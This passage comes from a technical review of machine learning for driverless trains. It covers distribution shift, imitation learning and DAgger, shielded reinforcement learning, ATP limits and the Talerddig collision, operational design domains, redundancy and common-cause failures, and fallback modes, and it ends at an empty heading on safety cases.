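Any monitor needs a threshold, and a fixed one works poorly when conditions change. In *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems*, Bouketta, Niar and Ouarnoughi (2026) reviewed 68 studies, many on faults in trains and track. They conclude that fixed thresholds often cause many false alarms or missed faults, and that many methods that did well in controlled tests did not carry over to real railway data. They also point out that some values are abnormal only in certain contexts. A hot brake is normal on a descent but suspicious on level track. Similarly, a dark image is normal at midnight but not at noon.

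Slow changes are a different problem because no single image looks unusual. If a camera mounting loosens over months, each day's images closely resemble the previous day's. To detect such a change, a monitor would have to compare a whole week's scores with those from the time of approval. Zeller and Schnitzer's project had not yet applied this kind of check.

Sikar and Garcez (2024), in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, propose that a system facing a sudden change should measure the shift and give up control once it passes a limit found by experiment. They tested this with a neural network that predicts steering angles for a toy car in a game engine. They brightened or darkened recorded images by adding the same amount to every pixel, from −120 to +120 on a scale of 0 to 255. The predictions followed the correct steering reasonably well up to a change of about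 40 and broke down between 40 and 80.

Sikar and Garcez prefer to measure shift by the overlap between the brightness histograms of two images. A histogram counts how many pixels have each brightness value. For each value, the method takes the smaller of the two counts, then adds these up and divides by the total number of pixels. Identical images have an overlap of 1. They propose accepting the network's output only if the overlap between the new image and a random training image is above 0.40.

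In their own figures, the rule separates safe changes from unsafe ones only roughly. They list 20 pairs of images and compare each pair twice, once with the second image brightened and once with it darkened. At a change of 80, all 40 comparisons fall below 0.40, so the rule correctly rejects them. At a change of 40, which they consider safe, the rule still rejects 14 of the 40. Two images from the same drive can differ considerably in brightness before anyone alters them, and the rule counts this ordinary variation as shift. Comparing each new image with many training images would probably reduce the problem.

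A histogram also ignores where the pixels are. Scrambling an image's pixels leaves its histogram unchanged, so the overlap with the original is still 1, even though no detector could use the scrambled image. A distant person who fills 27 pixels of an 8-million-pixel image changes the overlap by less than a thousandth of a percent. The overlap might change enough to reveal nightfall or a blinding sun, but not an obstacle that small.

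The limit of 0.40 applies to one network and one kind of change. Fog reduces contrast instead of shifting every pixel equally, so a detector might fail in fog at an overlap of 0.6 and still work in dim light at 0.35. A monitor using the 0.40 limit would then miss the failure in fog and raise a false alarm in dim light.

The principle behind the rule is still sound: every system has conditions in which it should stop relying on its model, and measuring where they begin is better than guessing. For a train, this would mean collecting labelled examples of obstacles at several levels of fog, darkness and dirt on the lens, and finding the level at which the detector's miss rate becomes unacceptable. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate at one level is below 1%, the detector must detect about 300 independent obstacles without a miss. Developers could do this for a few kinds of shift that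 they can name in advance, but the limits for unforeseen kinds would remain unmeasured.

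## Theory and simulation of learned driving control

A learned controller can cause its own distribution shift, even on a familiar line in familiar weather, because its errors change the situations it faces next. If it brakes late, the train will be going faster at each point on the approach than it would with a human driver, and the training data may contain no examples of that speed at that distance from the platform. A missed detection in one camera image, by contrast, does not by itself change the next image.

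### States under a driver and under a model

A state s is everything the controller uses to choose an action, such as the train's position, speed and remaining time. A policy π is a rule that picks an action for each state. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write d_π^t for the distribution of states at step t when π has chosen every earlier action, and d_π for the average of these distributions over all T steps of a run.

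Imitation learning trains a policy π to copy the recorded actions of a human driver, whose policy is π*. Training therefore reduces errors over d_π*, the distribution of states the driver encounters. In service, the model encounters states from d_π, the distribution its own actions produce. This is covariate shift, because the right action in each state stays the same.

Suppose drivers approach a station at 80 km/h and brake at 0.9 m/s², starting 274 m before the stopping mark. A model trained on their runs starts braking one second late, 22 m closer to the mark, and then applies the brake setting that drivers normally use at each position.

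| Distance to the mark | Speed with a driver | Speed with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 59 km/h | 63 km/h |
| 50 m | 34 km/h | 41 km/h |
| 0 m | 0 km/h | 23 km/h |

The gap grows as the train approaches the mark. Braking at 0.98 m/s² from the start would have closed it, and a driver who noticed the delay would have braked a little harder. Drivers are sometimes late too, so the recordings probably contain some of these corrections. The recordings contain few corrections for errors larger than drivers make.

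### How errors compound

Ross and Bagnell proved a limit on how much this can cost. Let ε be the probability that the model picks the wrong action in a state from the driver's runs. Let J be the expected total cost of a run, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

The T² arises because one mistake can lead to more at later steps. At each step, the model has a chance of about ε of making its first mistake. In the worst case, that mistake takes the train into unfamiliar states, and the model gets every remaining step wrong. The first mistake can happen at any of the T steps and can affect up to T steps.

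At five decisions a second, a two-minute run has 600 steps. With ε = 0.1%, a model that stayed in familiar states would make 0.6 mistakes per run on average. If every step after the first mistake were also a mistake, the average would be about 149, and about 502 for a run twice as long. Ross and colleagues point out that the bound is tight, meaning that on some problems the cost does grow with T².

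In train driving, the extra cost is usually lower because many mistakes can be corrected. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If ε is the error rate in the states the model itself reaches, the extra cost is at most uTε. With u = 5, this is only 3 for the two-minute run. In the station example, a train that can brake at up to 1.2 m/s² can still stop at the mark if it starts braking no more than about three seconds late. After that, even an expert could not stop it at the mark, so u becomes much larger.

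The better bound requires a low error rate in the model's own states, which a good score on drivers' recordings does not guarantee. Ross and colleagues therefore developed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects corrections in those states:

1. The expert drives, and the developers train a first model on the recorded states and actions.
2. The model drives, and the developers record the states it reaches.
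3. The expert gives the right action for each of these states.
4. The developers add the new examples to all the earlier ones, train a new model and repeat from step 2.
5. They keep the model that performs best in validation.

In the station example, the expert would label the late state with the harder braking it needs. After enough rounds, at least one of the models is guaranteed to have an extra cost of no more than about uTε_N, where ε_N is the lowest average error that any single model of the chosen type could achieve over all the states visited. If the model is too simple to represent the corrections, ε_N stays high and more rounds will not help. In a car-racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger did better than earlier imitation methods.

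A partly trained model could brake late, which no railway would allow with passengers on board, so the model would have to drive in a simulator. Human drivers would also find it hard to label the model's driving, because they would have to choose a brake setting for situations they would not have allowed to develop. A braking calculation could supply the labels instead, as a near-optimal planner did for Super Mario Bros.

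Recorded runs can supply corrections too. *Simulation-Driven Railway Delay Prediction* (2025) uses imitation learning to forecast delays, not to drive trains. When a simulated train drifts from its recorded journey, the method calculates the action that would bring it closest to the real train's next position. For a train one station behind, that action is "advance one station". The same idea could bring a late-braking train back to a recorded speed curve.

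DAgger does not remove the shift between the simulator and the railway, because d_π depends on how the train responds as well as on the policy. If the rails in the simulator are always dry, the model will not learn what to do on wet leaves. In the station example, a train that starts braking on time but decelerates at only 0.45 m/s² will pass the mark at 57 km/h.

Perfect imitation would also reproduce drivers' weaknesses. *Algorithmic Energy Management in Constrained Railway Traction Networks* (2026), a review of energy-saving methods, lists copying sub-optimal driving as an open problem. It found no settled method for verifying that learned control is safe when several trains share a power supply.

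### Predicting a driver's next command in OpenBVE

The 25 simulated runs into Newcastle in *Milestone Determination* also show how hard it is to judge a controller from recorded driving. The runs used OpenBVE, a cab-view train simulator, and produced more than two million data points. The models had to predict the next input from the time, speed, speed limit, acceleration, signal and engine state.

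The baseline was naive Bayes, which treats these observations as independent once the input is known. It multiplies the probability of each observation under a candidate input and picks the input with the highest result. The researchers' own model raises each probability to a power w:

Î = arg max over I of P(I) × Π P(o | I)^w_o.

A weight of 1 gives ordinary naive Bayes, and with a weight of 0 the observation has no effect. For example, if the observed speed is four times as likely under "power" as under "brake", a weight of 1.5 raises this ratio to 8, and a weight of 0.1 lowers it to about 1.15.

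The railway professional's weights differ between driving states. When the train is cruising, speed and the speed limit have a weight of 1.5 and acceleration only 0.1. When it is slowing down, acceleration also has a weight of 1.5, because the train must lose speed without stopping by mistake. Events along the route, which the paper calls milestones, mark changes between driving states. For example, the edge of a platform marks the start of the station approach.

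| Driving state | Naive Bayes | Chosen weights | Chosen weights and previous input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising | 65–75% | about 80% | about 90% |
| Acknowledging a signal warning | about 99% | about 99% | about 99% |
| Engine check | about 65% | about 60% | about 85% |
| Slowing down | about 85% | 95–99% | about 82–99% |
| Speeding up | about 85% | 95–99% | about 82–99% |

The weights helped most when the train was changing speed. The high scores for signal warnings are not very informative, since the only valid response is to set power and brake to zero. The professional also fine-tuned the weights for the best results, so the scores may be too high if the same runs were used for both tuning and testing.

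The column with the previous input is the hardest to interpret. Drivers often leave a lever in one position for many seconds, so a model can score well by repeating the last command. The last command in the recordings was usually sensible, but a model that drives has to use its own last command, which may be wrong. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which a model predicts each output from the previous one. With an error rate of 10% when the previous output is correct, it makes about 298 mistakes in 600 steps when it has to rely on its own outputs. This is an extreme case, because a train's speed would also show that something was wrong. But *Milestone Determination* reports that the version with previous inputs corrected too little when power and brake were low.

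The accuracy figures measure how often the model matches the next input in the simulator, not how safely it drives. A model could match 95% of inputs and still miss the moment to start braking, because that moment takes up very little of a run. The weights might also be wrong on other routes, since only one was tested. Even on that route, the simulator supplied the train's exact position and a perfect memory of earlier inputs, both of which the researchers struggled to reproduce outside it.

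### Reinforcement learning on unfamiliar sections

In reinforcement learning, the model tries actions in a simulator and receives a reward that depends on the results, so it does not need a driver to copy. It trains in states that its own actions produce, which largely avoids the mismatch between the states drivers encounter and those the model encounters, but the mismatch between the simulator and the railway remains.

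The case for learning is weaker in control than in perception, because engineers can describe a train's motion with equations. Conventional software can calculate a speed profile and make the train follow it. *Driving the future of autonomous train operation* (2025), from the European research programme Europe's Rail, covers both functions for trains up to GoA4. According to *Algorithmic Energy Management in Constrained Railway Traction Networks*, one reason for the interest in learning is that physics-based models take a long time to compute.

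Most learned controllers for trains can break the speed limit unless something stops them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced the shield, a component that overrides only actions that would violate a safety rule. Developers compute the shield in advance from the rule and a simplified model of how the environment behaves.

*How to ensure a safe control strategy?* (Zhao, 2023) applied a shield to simulated trains on Line 17 of the Chengdu metro. The controller chose a power or brake level from the train's position, speed and running time. Its reward fell with energy use, deviation from the timetable and abrupt changes in acceleration. If the chosen level would break the speed rule, a search through possible next steps replaced it with the safe level that had the best long-term reward. An additional network learned from these replacements so that the shield would be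 needed less often.

The trains never exceeded the limit on any of the 16 sections, counting each direction separately. Runs with a learning algorithm called SAC averaged at most 0.34 overrides, compared with between 18 and 104 with a shield but without the search and additional network.

Zhao then ran controllers trained on section 8 on the seven other sections in the same direction. The table gives the results for SAC.

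| Section | Planned time | Controller trained on this section | Controller trained on section 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 s | 108 s | 97 s |
| 2 | 204 s | 208 s | 391 s |
| 3 | 259 s | 268 s | 500 s |
| 4 | 101 s | 108 s | 139 s |
| 5 | 103 s | 108 s | 134 s |
| 6 | 106 s | 110 s | 117 s |
| 7 | 138 s | 139 s | 293 s |

The shield overrode no commands in these runs, even though the train took about twice as long as planned on three sections. A shield that checks only speed cannot detect a controller that drives far too slowly.

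In the other direction, with an algorithm called DDPG, the shield overrode the controller 18 to 56 times per run, compared with averages of 0.2 to 27 for controllers trained on the section. On section 3, the train took 19 minutes instead of less than five.

As a comparison, Zhao replaced the controller with a constant command for full power. On section 7, the shield overrode this command 60 times, compared with 39 times for the DDPG controller from section 8. A run without speeding is therefore weak evidence that the controller has learned anything useful, and any test result should include the number of overrides. Zhao counts the DDPG run as a successful transfer, although it took 46 seconds longer than planned and the study otherwise allows 30. Zhao also calls the transfer experiment "not rigorous".

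The shift in this experiment was fairly mild. All the sections belong to one line without steep slopes, and the simulated train always weighed 337.8 tonnes. Zhao also randomly changed up to half of the commands, by up to half of full power or braking, and the speed profiles stayed very similar. But random changes partly cancel out, whereas a slippery rail weakens every brake command.

Other work covers more varied conditions. Sophia University's *Researchers develop a new reinforcement learning framework* (2026) describes a controller by Mingyu Lyu and Masafumi Miyatake that stores earlier train states and is first trained on examples of expert driving. A safety filter overrides commands that would break a speed limit or make it impossible to brake in time. In simulations of sections about 2 km long, with slopes, changing speed limits and set arrival times, the controller learned faster and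 performed better than four standard algorithms. The listed conditions do not include slippery rails, but memory could help there because a controller that stores its last few brake commands can detect that the train is slowing less than expected.

*A DQN-Based Algorithm for Operational Optimization of Freight Trains* trained a controller for long, steep descents, with a random entry speed for each run. In simulation, the controller applied the air brakes before the train reached the speed limit. Randomising the starting conditions is an easy way to widen the range of states in training, but it covers only the variables that the developers randomise.

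In *Practical Intelligent Automatic Train Operations which Optimize Switching Times Autonomously*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied a learned method to Xi'an Metro Line 9. Their system adjusts its control strategy as trains wear, and they report comfortable rides, precise stops and low energy use. Adjusting the strategy in service addresses data drift directly, but it also means that the controller can come to differ from the one engineers originally tested.

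Few tests cover unfamiliar slopes, loads or delays, and even fewer seem to cover slippery rails. This gap is serious because low adhesion can also defeat the system meant to catch the controller's errors.

### Which control errors ATP can catch

ATP works much like a shield around the whole driving system, and it works the same way whether a person, ordinary software or a learned model is driving. *Braking curves*, a page from the European Union Agency for Railways, explains how ETCS determines when to brake. The on-board computer uses a mathematical model of the train's brakes and the track ahead to predict how quickly the train can slow down.

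| Control error | Response of ATP |
|---|---|
| Driving above the speed limit | Brakes the train |
| Braking too late for the end of the permitted distance | Brakes the train, which stops in time if the brakes and rails perform as predicted |
| Passing the stopping mark at a platform with permission to continue | None |
| Driving far too slowly | None |
| Driving at a permitted speed towards an obstacle | None |
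| Breaking a temporary speed limit that never reached the train | None |

The late-braking model from the station example would therefore pass the mark at 23 km/h without intervention if its permission extended beyond the platform. Passengers would miss their stop, but the train would not enter a section reserved for another.

The case in the last row of the table has occurred in practice. *Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes how the signalling system sent no temporary speed restrictions to four trains in Wales one morning in October 2017. One train approached a level crossing at 80 km/h instead of 30 km/h, the limit that gave people at the crossing enough warning. Nobody was hurt. According to a follow-up by the British regulator, ORR (2024), tests of the system in use since May 2022 showed that this failure can no longer occur.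 The follow-up adds that conventional testing cannot fully guarantee software, so the case for the system rests mainly on compliance with development standards. RAIB has since opened a preliminary examination of another ETCS failure, near Welshpool in September 2026.

A fatal collision on the same network shows what happens when the braking prediction is wrong. In October 2024, a human-driven train was due to stop in a passing loop at Talerddig in Wales to let another train pass. According to RAIB's *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig, Powys* (2026), ETCS applied the full service brake about 640 m before the stopping point, at 91 km/h. It commanded the emergency brake about 140 m later, but on this type of train the emergency brake provides no more force than the full service brake. The train passed the stopping point at about 54 km/h, slid down a slope and hit the oncoming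 train, killing a passenger.

Stopping within 640 m from 91 km/h requires an average deceleration of about 0.50 m/s². The speeds in the report imply that the train achieved about 0.32 m/s², even with some help from an uphill approach. ETCS intervened, but the rails could not provide enough grip. RAIB found that the signalling system's safety model assumed a predictable braking rate regardless of grip. Grip on the approach was low, but not exceptionally so for October. The automatic sander, which drops sand on the rails to improve grip, did not work. The driver did not activate the emergency sander, which software would have to do on a driverless train.

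The approach speed also contributed to the accident, and a learned controller could approach just as fast. If a deceleration of 0.5 m/s² was always available in training, the controller would not have learned to approach more slowly in autumn. A shield with the same braking model as ATP would also allow the approach. The controller, the shield and ATP could all fail together, even on separate computers, because they share the same wrong assumption about braking.

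ETCS can allow for poor grip if the affected stretch of track is entered in advance. ERA (2024), the handbook for the agency's braking calculator, lists a reduced-adhesion area among the inputs, along with the slope of the track. Developers could test how a learned controller copes with poor grip by lowering the available deceleration in small steps until the train first overruns its stopping point. The steps would have to go below 0.45 m/s², half the normal rate in the station example, because a test that ended there would not have covered the conditions at Talerddig.

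## System designs that limit the harm of a wrong perception

Designers of driverless trains have to expect perception errors, because no training set or test covers everything that can happen on an open line. They can restrict where the train runs, check the detector with components that fail for different reasons, and keep learned software out of most safety functions. They can also decide in advance what the train will do when its perception may be unreliable. Most of these designs exist only on paper or in simulation, so the case for them rests mainly on argument.

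### Limits on where the train runs

The simplest measure is a narrow operational design domain (ODD). If a railway allows driverless running on only one line, by day and at up to 80 km/h, the detector does not have to work at night, on other routes or over kilometre-long braking distances. All other journeys still need a driver.

DIN's *Specification of Operational Design Domain in Rail* (2025), or DIN DKE SPEC 99004, gives engineers a common way to describe such limits by sorting operating conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. According to VDE's *Putting safe AI on the rails* (2025), a press release from the German electrical engineering association, the specification came out of safe.trAIn, the project on driverless regional trains that Zeller and colleagues described. The specification covers the ODD from the first operational concept to service, with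 separate steps for data balancing, testing and monitoring.

A written limit on operating conditions works only if the training data cover the conditions inside it and the train can detect when it has left them. This is easy for routes and speeds, which the train protection system already tracks. It is harder for weather, because a sensor on the train measures the air around it, while a fog bank may be 600 m ahead.

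Boucault and colleagues at the French safety authority want a guarantee that the system never runs outside its approved "area of use", which may include limits on speed, light and weather. No one can strictly guarantee this for a train that runs through changeable weather, but it is possible to guarantee that the system will detect the change and switch to a degraded mode, provided that the approval also covers that mode.

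### Very small ODD units

Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, propose that developers divide the ODD into very small units called micro-ODDs, such as "a person standing on straight track, 100 to 200 m ahead, in light rain by day". Developers then check that the training data represent each unit properly and test the model on each one separately. The idea comes from *Towards the Quantitative Verification of Deep Learning for Safe Perception* (2022), a paper on automated driving that derives performance targets for each learned component from the acceptable risk.

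Railway software standards call for engineers to trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, but no line of code in a neural network corresponds to "detect people in rain". Small units partly make up for this, because engineers can at least trace the requirement to a set of training examples and a test result.

Small units also protect against one kind of distribution shift. If a share w_i of obstacles appears in unit i, where the detector's miss rate is m_i, the overall miss rate is

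M = Σ w_i × m_i ≤ the largest m_i.

A detector that misses at most 1% of obstacles in every unit also misses at most 1% overall, even if the weather or the timetable changes each unit's share. The detector in the river valley example would have failed a test of this limit because it missed 10% of obstacles in fog, although its average miss rate in the original tests was only 0.69%.

This protection doesn't cover fog denser than any in the tests or an object that no unit includes. It also requires a lot of testing. If each unit needs about 300 independent obstacles without a miss, 500 units need 150,000. If the true miss rate were exactly 1% in every unit, about 25 of the 500 would still pass by chance.

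Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, tried the approach on a simulated shunting locomotive in the Munich North freight yard. The locomotive had to leave a dead-end track, obey a signal, pass several switches and stop on track 112, always in sunshine around midday. They divided the journey into four scenarios, each adding a new element such as another switch. For obstacles they used cubes with edges of 0.5 to 3 m, because the locomotive has to stop for any large object, whatever it is. They ran eight variations, each with six cube sizes and an empty track, for a total of 56 test runs.

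The software under test, KaITrain, groups nearby lidar points into clusters and checks whether any sufficiently large cluster lies in the space the train needs. It doesn't classify obstacles. This method worked for cubes up to almost 2 m, but with the default settings it failed to cluster larger ones, so a simulated locomotive could hit an obstacle the size of a wagon.

The map caused a different error. It represented the 1.5 km route with only 27 points, about 58 m apart, joined by straight lines. On a curve with a radius of 200 m, these lines are up to 2 m off the real track. As a result, the software misclassified some cubes beside the track as being on the train's path, and the locomotive stopped for them.

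None of these faults involved a learned model, so conventional checks need testing as thoroughly as learned ones. The experiment also shows that small units can reveal faults quickly. However, it covered only one kind of weather, and a cube is easier to detect than some obstacles, such as a person lying across the rails, who is lower than the smallest cube.

### Approval route by route

Hunter and colleagues object that ODDs lead to a "state explosion", in which the number of combinations of conditions grows too fast to test. Ten conditions with four values each give more than a million combinations. They prefer the operational domain model that SACRED starts with, which lists the hazards in an area.

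An ODD describes what a particular system can handle, so it may leave out whatever the system handles badly. An operational domain model instead describes what occurs on the line itself. If cattle regularly stray onto the line, the model should include them even if no detector has learned to recognise them, which makes the gap in the training data visible.

The model shortens the list of requirements, but somebody still has to work out which combinations of conditions matter and test them. Hunter and colleagues would list operation in rain and operation in the dark as two requirements, whereas an ODD would also address rain in the dark. A detector might cope with rain by day and with dry nights, but still fail when wet rails reflect station lights at night.

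The same group's *Milestone Determination* recommends analysing safety route by route and rejects the assumption that a single dataset can support all perception needs. It cites Hong and colleagues' objection that route-specific analysis doesn't scale, and accepts this limitation.

There is a good case for route-specific models. A model for one line can learn where every signal is and what the background looks like, which makes anything new easier to detect. Testers can also stage obstacles at the actual curves and crossings on that line.

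The case for training models on pooled data from many routes is at least as strong for detecting obstacles. A year of recordings from one line may contain only a few obstacles, so a model trained on that line alone would hardly learn what they look like. It might also fail when a signaller diverts the train onto another line. In the small test on Deutsche Bahn images, a detector got worse at finding people after training on a few minutes of footage from one city. Varied images improved the detectors in RAIL-BENCH.

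Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska point out in *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control* that growing vegetation, new noise barriers and even a ban on herbicides can also change how a line looks. They expect that railways will have to update their 3D maps and landmarks regularly. A model that relies on the look of one line would need new data and tests just as often.

The two positions can be reconciled because training and approval are separate decisions. Developers can train one detector on pooled data, then test and approve it on each route with that route's hazards and map. Similarly, drivers already know what a person on the track looks like and spend weeks or months learning where the signals are. This approach still requires a round of tests per route, but not thousands of recorded obstacles from each one.

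### Checks that fail for different reasons

Thomas and Conrad expect these measures to give a single learned component only a low safety integrity level, too low for most safety-critical uses. They therefore add measures in the surrounding system, such as pairing learned components with conventional ones, taking a vote among the outputs of dissimilar models, monitoring inputs for unfamiliar data, and checking results against maps and positioning data.

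In a doer-checker pair, one component does the task and another checks the result. For example, a neural network might look for people and vehicles while a conventional lidar algorithm checks whether anything occupies the track. The lidar algorithm could detect a boulder without having been trained on one. The rule for combining the two outputs affects safety. The signal monitor that Gruteser and colleagues tested made simulated trains less safe because it rejected correct detections. The train should brake if either component reports an obstacle. This rule increases false alarms. If two components each raise them on 0.1% of images and err independently, the pair raises them on nearly 0.2%.

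*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) measures how much object detectors can compensate for each other's errors. Nagao and Machida ran different detectors on 2,000 images from a simulated car's front camera and counted both missed objects and false detections as errors. For each combination of detectors, they calculated the share of objects that at least one detector handled correctly, which is the most any vote could achieve, and the share that all of them handled correctly.

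| Detectors | At least one correct | All correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| 2 | 90.4% | 72.5% |
| 3 | 93.2% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 95.6% | 62.8% |

Voting cannot correct the remaining 4.4%, where all five detectors are wrong. If each detector had erred independently on 19.4% of objects, all five would have been wrong on only about 0.03%. The comparison is rough, because the detectors differ in quality and each adds its own false detections to the count, but it suggests that the detectors share many errors.

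Similar detectors help least. Two versions of YOLO reached 84.5%, while a pair with different designs, FCOS and SSD, reached 92.9%. One detector running on five cameras mounted side by side reached 90.3%. Adding detectors can also make the final output worse. When at least half had to agree, mean average precision fell from 60.9 with four detectors to 55.9 with five. These results come from simulated road scenes, so the percentages may not carry over to railways, but there is no obvious reason why rail detectors trained on the same few datasets would share fewer errors.

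### When every channel fails at once

Calculations for redundant systems usually multiply the miss rates of the channels, meaning separate chains of sensor and software. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* does this for driverless freight trains running at up to 120 km/h. Each module has two channels, one with a neural network and one with conventional image processing, and reports an obstacle if either channel does. If each channel misses 4% of obstacles independently, the module misses

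0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016, or 0.16%.

The train has three such modules and brakes unless all of them report a clear track. With two obstacles or episodes of degraded sensor data per day, the rate of dangerous misses is

2/24 × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

This is about 300 times better than the paper's limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, although every single channel is fairly poor.

Now suppose that something defeats every channel at once in a share c of encounters. It could be fog, or an object that none of the models has learned. With n channels that each miss a share p of the other obstacles, the chance that all miss is

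P = c + (1 − c) × pⁿ.

Adding channels shrinks only the second term. The table shows the result for p = 4%.

| Channels | No common cause | Common cause in 1 of 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 miss in 25 | 1 miss in 24 |
| 2 | 1 miss in 625 | 1 miss in 385 |
| 6 | 1 miss in 244 million | 1 miss in 1,000 |

With six channels and this common cause, the rate of dangerous misses is 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, about 830 times the limit. The system would meet the limit only if the common cause occurred in no more than about one encounter in 830,000. Nobody could show that by testing, especially for objects that nobody has anticipated.

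*Probabilistic Risk Assessment* treats fog as detectable. If consecutive images look identical and show no shapes, at least one channel should report a fault, and the train makes an emergency stop. The calculation assumes independence only for the remaining cases. Treating fog as detectable is reasonable when the fog is thick, but thin fog can hide a person 600 m away while the nearby track stays clearly visible. The images would then still show shapes, so they would not trigger a fault report.

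The paper also proposes a statistical test of independence. For each test image, an algorithm identifies the pixels essential to each channel's answer, and a chi-squared test checks whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are, developers retrain the network or change its structure. But channels that rely on different pixels can still fail on the same image. One might recognise a car by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille, and both would miss it if snow covered the whole car. The test is also limited to images from an existing database, so it can't show how the channels behave with unfamiliar objects.

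Redundancy is more useful if designers choose it for a particular shift. Radar works much better than cameras in fog. An algorithm that looks for any solid object on the track is more likely to detect a boulder than is a third neural network with the same categories as the first two. Both can still miss a thin branch, which may return few lidar points and a weak radar echo. According to *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the European standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, which leaves out errors that come from training.

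A map is a good check on signal detection. If the map shows a signal 300 m ahead and the detector finds none, the train can slow down without knowing why the detector failed. Maps don't show obstacles such as fallen trees, so this check can't replace obstacle detection. A map can also help to decide which track an object is on, if the map and the train's position are accurate enough. When they aren't, the train can make false stops, as happened in KaITrain.

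### A controller that separates protection from driving

Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska designed their controller as a thought experiment to see how much of a driverless train engineers could still approve by conventional methods. Its central component, the kernel, handles automatic train protection (ATP), decides when to brake for an obstacle and switches between operating modes. Engineers specify all the kernel's behaviour in advance with formal models, so it needs no machine learning.

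| Part | Task | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Protects the train and chooses its operating mode | None |
| ATO | Drives within the kernel's limits | Optional, for example to save energy |
| Obstacle detection | Finds obstacles and estimates their distance | In one or both channels |
| Signal classification | Reads lineside signals | In one or both channels |
| Refined positioning | Locates the train from signs and landmarks | In one or both channels |
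| Passenger supervision | Checks that nobody is in danger at the doors | In one or both channels |
| Vehicle health | Notices faults that a driver would hear or feel | Probably, but left out of the assessment |

The four modules with two channels also have a voter. If the channels disagree about a signal, the voter outputs "stop". If they report different distances to an obstacle, it passes on the shorter one. If they keep disagreeing about whether there is an obstacle, it reports a failure, and the kernel switches to a more cautious mode.

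Like ordinary ATP, the kernel brakes the train if ATO drives too fast. But if both channels of the obstacle detector miss a car on a level crossing, the voter reports a clear track, the kernel doesn't brake, and ATO continues at full speed, even though every conventional part has worked as specified. The separation prevents learned driving software from overriding the protection system, but it can't protect the train from a missed obstacle, because the kernel relies on the trained networks' output.

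The number of neural networks that affect safety depends partly on the line's signalling. On a line with only lamp signals, a misread signal can give the kernel a false permission. Radio signalling removes signal reading from the safety-critical part of the train, but it costs money to install.

Haxthausen and colleagues conclude that freight trains and metros with this design could gain approval, but high-speed passenger trains could not, because they found no evidence of reliable obstacle detection above 120 km/h. At 120 km/h, a train braking at 0.9 m/s² needs about 620 m to stop, and most freight trains brake more gently. The design is also meant to operate normally in any weather, day or night. Limiting it to conditions in which the detectors have tested well would strengthen the argument for approval, though an assessor's acceptance would still depend on the safety case.

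### Slowing down, stopping and calling for help

Haxthausen and colleagues describe a train with two fallback modes that need no driver on board. In degraded operation, the train still drives itself but more slowly, for instance until it passes a trackside beacon that confirms its position. In remote operation, a person in a control centre drives it. If remote driving isn't possible either, a driver has to board the train or another locomotive has to tow it away. Fixed rules govern all changes between modes.

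Driving slowly helps when the detector still works, but only at short range. At a deceleration of 0.9 m/s², and ignoring the time before the brakes act, the highest speed from which a train can stop within its detection range is 68 km/h for a range of 200 m and 34 km/h for 50 m. At 34 km/h, 10 km of line takes almost 18 minutes, compared with less than 4 minutes at 160 km/h. If the detector doesn't recognise an object at any distance, driving slowly only makes the collision less severe.

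A remote driver can recognise a boulder that no model has learned to recognise. But in fog, the driver sees the same grey images as the detector, so remote driving and the detector it backs up share a common cause of failure. Remote driving also needs a reliable radio link. Haxthausen and colleagues add that the train must detect when it needs help. This requirement brings back the weaknesses of monitors, because a train that misses an obstacle and detects nothing unusual will not request help.

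Even stopping the train can cause harm and delay. Emergency braking can throw standing passengers to the floor. If a driver takes an hour to reach the train on a line with a service every ten minutes, six more trains will be waiting or diverted. Passengers stuck for long enough may climb out onto the track. A train that stopped for each of the 3.6 false alarms an hour calculated earlier would hardly be usable.

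Sometimes stopping is the wrong reaction altogether. Boucault and colleagues describe a simplified obstacle detector that reports a human, an animal, a tree, a rock, smoke or no obstacle. If the detector reports no obstacle, the train carries on as before. It makes an emergency stop for every reported obstacle except smoke. For smoke, it accelerates to the maximum permitted speed, presumably to carry the passengers away from a fire. They use the example to show that the safety of a detector depends on what the train does with each answer. Some errors then matter far more than others:

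| In front of the train | Detector's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | Tree | The train brakes, as it should |
| Smoke | Rock | The train stops in or near the smoke |
| Person | Smoke | The train accelerates towards the person |
| Thick fog | Smoke | The train accelerates when it can see least |

The last row is a case of covariate shift that could easily go unnoticed in an ordinary accuracy score. Fog and smoke can look alike in a camera image, and a detector trained with few foggy images might confuse them. With this rule, that confusion would make the train speed up when it should slow down.

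The example is also a problem for voting. The voters in Haxthausen and colleagues' design can settle a disagreement by choosing the more cautious answer. If one channel reports smoke and the other a rock, there may be no cautious answer, since braking could leave passengers in a fire and accelerating could cause a collision. A better rule would let the train accelerate only if another kind of sensor, such as radar, shows a clear track. The rule should also depend on the train's location, which the train can determine from its map even when the cameras show nothing. If there is smoke in a tunnel, driving on to the end may be right, while on open track there is usually less reason to hurry.

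## Safety cases and what regulators ask for

Before a driverless train can carry passengers, its developers have to use a safety case to convince an independent assessor and a rail authority that it is safe enough. For a learned detector, the safety case also needs evidence about the training data and the detector's behaviour in conditions that nobody can list completely.

### The safe.trAIn safety case

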